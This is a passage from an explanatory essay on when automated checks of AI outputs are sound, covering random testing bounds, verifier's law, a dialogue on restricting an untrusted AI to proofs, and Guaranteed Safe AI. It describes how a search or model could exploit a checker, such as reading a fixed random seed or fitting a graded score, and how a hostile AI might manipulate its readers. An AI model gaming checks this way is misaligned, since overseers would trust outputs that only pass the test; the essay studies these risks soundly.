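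The test has to be complete. The faulty network correctly sorts every list of three zeros and ones except 1, 1, 0, so a test suite without that list would pass it.

The candidate also has to be a network, because an ordinary program could sort zeros and ones correctly and return an empty list for everything else. A checker that accepts only a list of position pairs rules this out, so requiring inert data also makes full coverage possible here. The checker can score each network exactly by counting its comparisons, so a search for the smallest network can safely keep the top scorer.

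### Random tests with a proven error bound

When complete testing is impractical, a theorem may still limit how often a wrong candidate passes. Suppose a model generates an identity, a claim that two polynomial formulas are equal for all values of their variables. Multiplying out the formulas may take too long, so the checker picks random whole numbers for the variables and calculates both sides exactly.

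If the identity is false, subtracting one side from the other leaves a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere. With one variable, a polynomial of degree d is zero for at most d values, so at most d values can fool the checker. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. If the checker draws each variable's value independently and uniformly from a set of N numbers, then

P(a false identity passes) ≤ d/N.

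A false identity of degree 100 has at most about a 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ chance of passing the test when the values are drawn at random from 2⁶¹ numbers. In a search over a billion candidates, the chance that any false identity passes is still less than one in 20 million. Testing each candidate at a second, independent point would square the bound for a single candidate, to about 2 × 10⁻³³.

A checker that tests an identity at a random point must draw the point after the candidate is fixed. If it always used x = 5, the false identity x² = 25 would pass. Developers often fix the starting value of a random number generator so that they can repeat a test, but a model that can read this value can work out the point in advance. A graded score can also reveal the point. If the checker reused one point and reported how far apart the two sides were, a search could make them match at that point and nowhere else.

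KernelBench also uses random inputs, but no such theorem applies to it. A GPU kernel is arbitrary code, and nothing limits how often a wrong kernel agrees with the reference.

A program can still check an individual result from such a kernel. To check that C is the product of two matrices A and B, it can pick a random vector v and compare A(Bv) with Cv. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, this takes about 50 million multiplications, instead of 69 billion to recompute AB. If the arithmetic is exact, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma applies with d = 1. Rounding would require a tolerance and weaken the guarantee.

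The sorting function from the first example can have the same protection. No finite set of tests shows that it works on every list, but a separate program can check, as each output appears, that it is in order and contains the same items as the input. Although the function is running code, its output is inert data. If this check stays in place after the search ends, a wrong answer can't get through unnoticed, though the function might still return a wrong answer or none.

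### Tasks that fail a condition

Most software has no exact statement of everything it should do. Jason Wei (2025) writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly verify it. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site would leak passwords to an attacker or lose messages when a million people log in at once.

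An existing program can sometimes serve as the missing statement. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest translating code from C to Rust and proving that the two programs are equivalent. Equivalence is exact and covers every permitted input, but it also preserves any bug in the original that nobody thought to exclude. They therefore also require the new code to be free of specified kinds of security flaw.

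Speed fails for a different reason. A requirement such as "runs in less than a millisecond" is exact, but the checker has to run the candidate to measure its speed, and the result depends on the hardware and the input. A developer could instead count the operations in a fixed list of instructions, as a checker counts comparisons in a sorting network. The count would be exact, but it would predict running time only roughly, since memory access and parallel execution also affect speed.

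For prose, even stating the property to be checked is difficult. A program can count words and confirm that every quotation appears in its source, but it can't confirm that a quotation supports the writer's point or that the essay is worth reading. Wei notes that checking every factual statement in an essay might take longer than writing it.

Effects on people are even harder to check. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test. Even then, the result would be an estimate for the people who took part. Chatbot advice is also hard to check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

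Restating a task in checkable form can change the task, though AI's success in mathematics makes the approach attractive. For example, a publisher might replace "a clear explanation" with a limit on sentence length. That rule is exact, but a search can satisfy it with short sentences that explain nothing. *Brute intelligence*, a newsletter essay from July 2026, asks whether people should turn more problems into "math problems", but accepts that many decisions depend on taste or on talking to people.

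### Is checking easier than solving?

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The ideal task has an objective truth that everyone agrees on. Its check is fast, can handle many solutions at once, closely tracks quality and gives a graded score.

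These properties help a model learn quickly, but they don't make a check sound. A score can track quality closely and still overrate one answer in 1,000, which is enough to ruin a large search that selects the top-scoring answer. A proof checker lacks one of Wei's properties because it gives no partial credit, but it comes much closer to soundness than most graded scores.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size, a problem AlphaEvolve worked on. The problem has all five properties, but whether a search can exploit the check depends on how the program handles rounding when it tests for overlaps.

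As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so hard-to-verify tasks rarely get a comparable test. A high score also shows only that the answers pass the benchmark's check.

Wei doesn't claim that checking is always easier than solving, as the diet example shows. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2022 that the idea is false in general. People who believe it tend to think of problems like Sudoku and factoring, which belong to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Because NP is defined this way, it would not be surprising if its problems were easier to check than to solve.

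Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this by writing a program that prints one word. Checking is much harder, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

The person who sets the task can reject any program that doesn't clearly stop. For example, a checker could accept only programs in which every loop repeats a fixed number of times. It would reject many programs that do stop, but it would never accept one that runs forever.

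Turing's theorem rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, but a search needs only one that accepts no wrong candidates and accepts some right ones that the model can find. If the checker also rejects some right candidates, the search has to try more, but the result is no less trustworthy.

The reply is weaker when the filter is a person's sense that a program looks clear, since a clear-looking program can still have a flaw. The reply also depends on the strict rule allowing enough programs to be useful. Programs restricted to fixed loops can still do many calculations, but nobody knows a similar rule that accepts only plans that won't hurt anyone and still accepts a worthwhile number of them.

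In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his broader disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to this question. In Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, which would mean people can safely delegate a great deal of work, including to AI.

Confirming that a large program has no security flaws is very hard, but confirming a particular flaw is usually easy once someone demonstrates an attack. The attack proves that the flaw exists, so people can delegate the search for flaws and trust each one it finds this way. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the program is secure, because that claim covers every possible attack.

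### Asking an AI only for proofs

If proofs are among the few outputs that a program can check soundly, people could ask a powerful and possibly hostile AI only for proofs. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, examines this idea. Its characters, Alice and Bob, discuss how to get useful answers from an AI they don't trust.

Bob objects to each of Alice's early designs. An AI that answers freely could manipulate the people reading its answers. Even one that only chose between two policies could pick the one that served its own ends. Alice finally proposes that the AI prove theorems chosen in advance, within standard set theory. Only a verifier would read each proof, and it would output just 0 or 1 before being destroyed with thermite.

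Bob agrees that this system might work but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when the dialogue was written, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Bob says that in his research on AI safety, "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems". If the AI suggested the theorems as well, it could again influence what people build.

Bob's standard for usefulness is very high, since he asks whether the system could protect the world from other dangerous AI. Many people want theorems proved for less dramatic reasons, such as to settle the open problems in Google DeepMind's collection or to show that lean-zip is correct.

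A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal more than one fact. A reader makes this point about logic puzzles in a comment on the page, and it applies to factoring too. Someone could ask for a proof that a number has a factor in the lower half of a range, then repeat the question for ever smaller ranges until only one possibility remained.

Bob's objection holds for larger goals. Turning "cure this disease" or "make this country safer" into a theorem would require an exact account of medicine or politics that a person could review, and a sound verifier doesn't help produce that account.

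### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose Guaranteed Safe AI, a way to extend proof to actions in the world. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

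The proof is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a plan with n steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is at least 99.9% if the error rate per step is one in a million, but that lower bound falls to 37% if the rate is one in 1,000.

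Search makes a low error rate harder to justify because it keeps plans that look safe in the model, including plans that look safe only because the model is wrong. The carbon-atom search exploited its energy model in this way. The bound on ε therefore has to hold even for actions a search has selected, and an average taken from ordinary situations isn't enough to show that.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues more broadly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small modern language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verification tools.

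The second criticism doesn't apply to every version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check an AI's output instead of the AI itself, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI's parameters. Likewise, a person can check a proof from a language model without understanding the model.

They answer the criticism about the world model by saying that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also allow for a wider range of outcomes than could really occur, rather than predict exactly what will happen, so that a plan passes only if it is safe in all of them. The conservative score for the moving sofa used the same principle. Geometry supplied the safety margin there, but no theorem limits how people might react to an AI that talks to them.

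Whether a sound check is feasible depends heavily on the property being checked, as the dispute over machines that make DNA shows. Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal to require such machines to prove each sequence safe for humans, and says this would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues list a similar goal among their examples, but also an easier one, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens.

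If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the rule is exact and a biologist can review the list. Each order is inert data that a program can compare with the list. The check could be sound for that rule and still approve a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.
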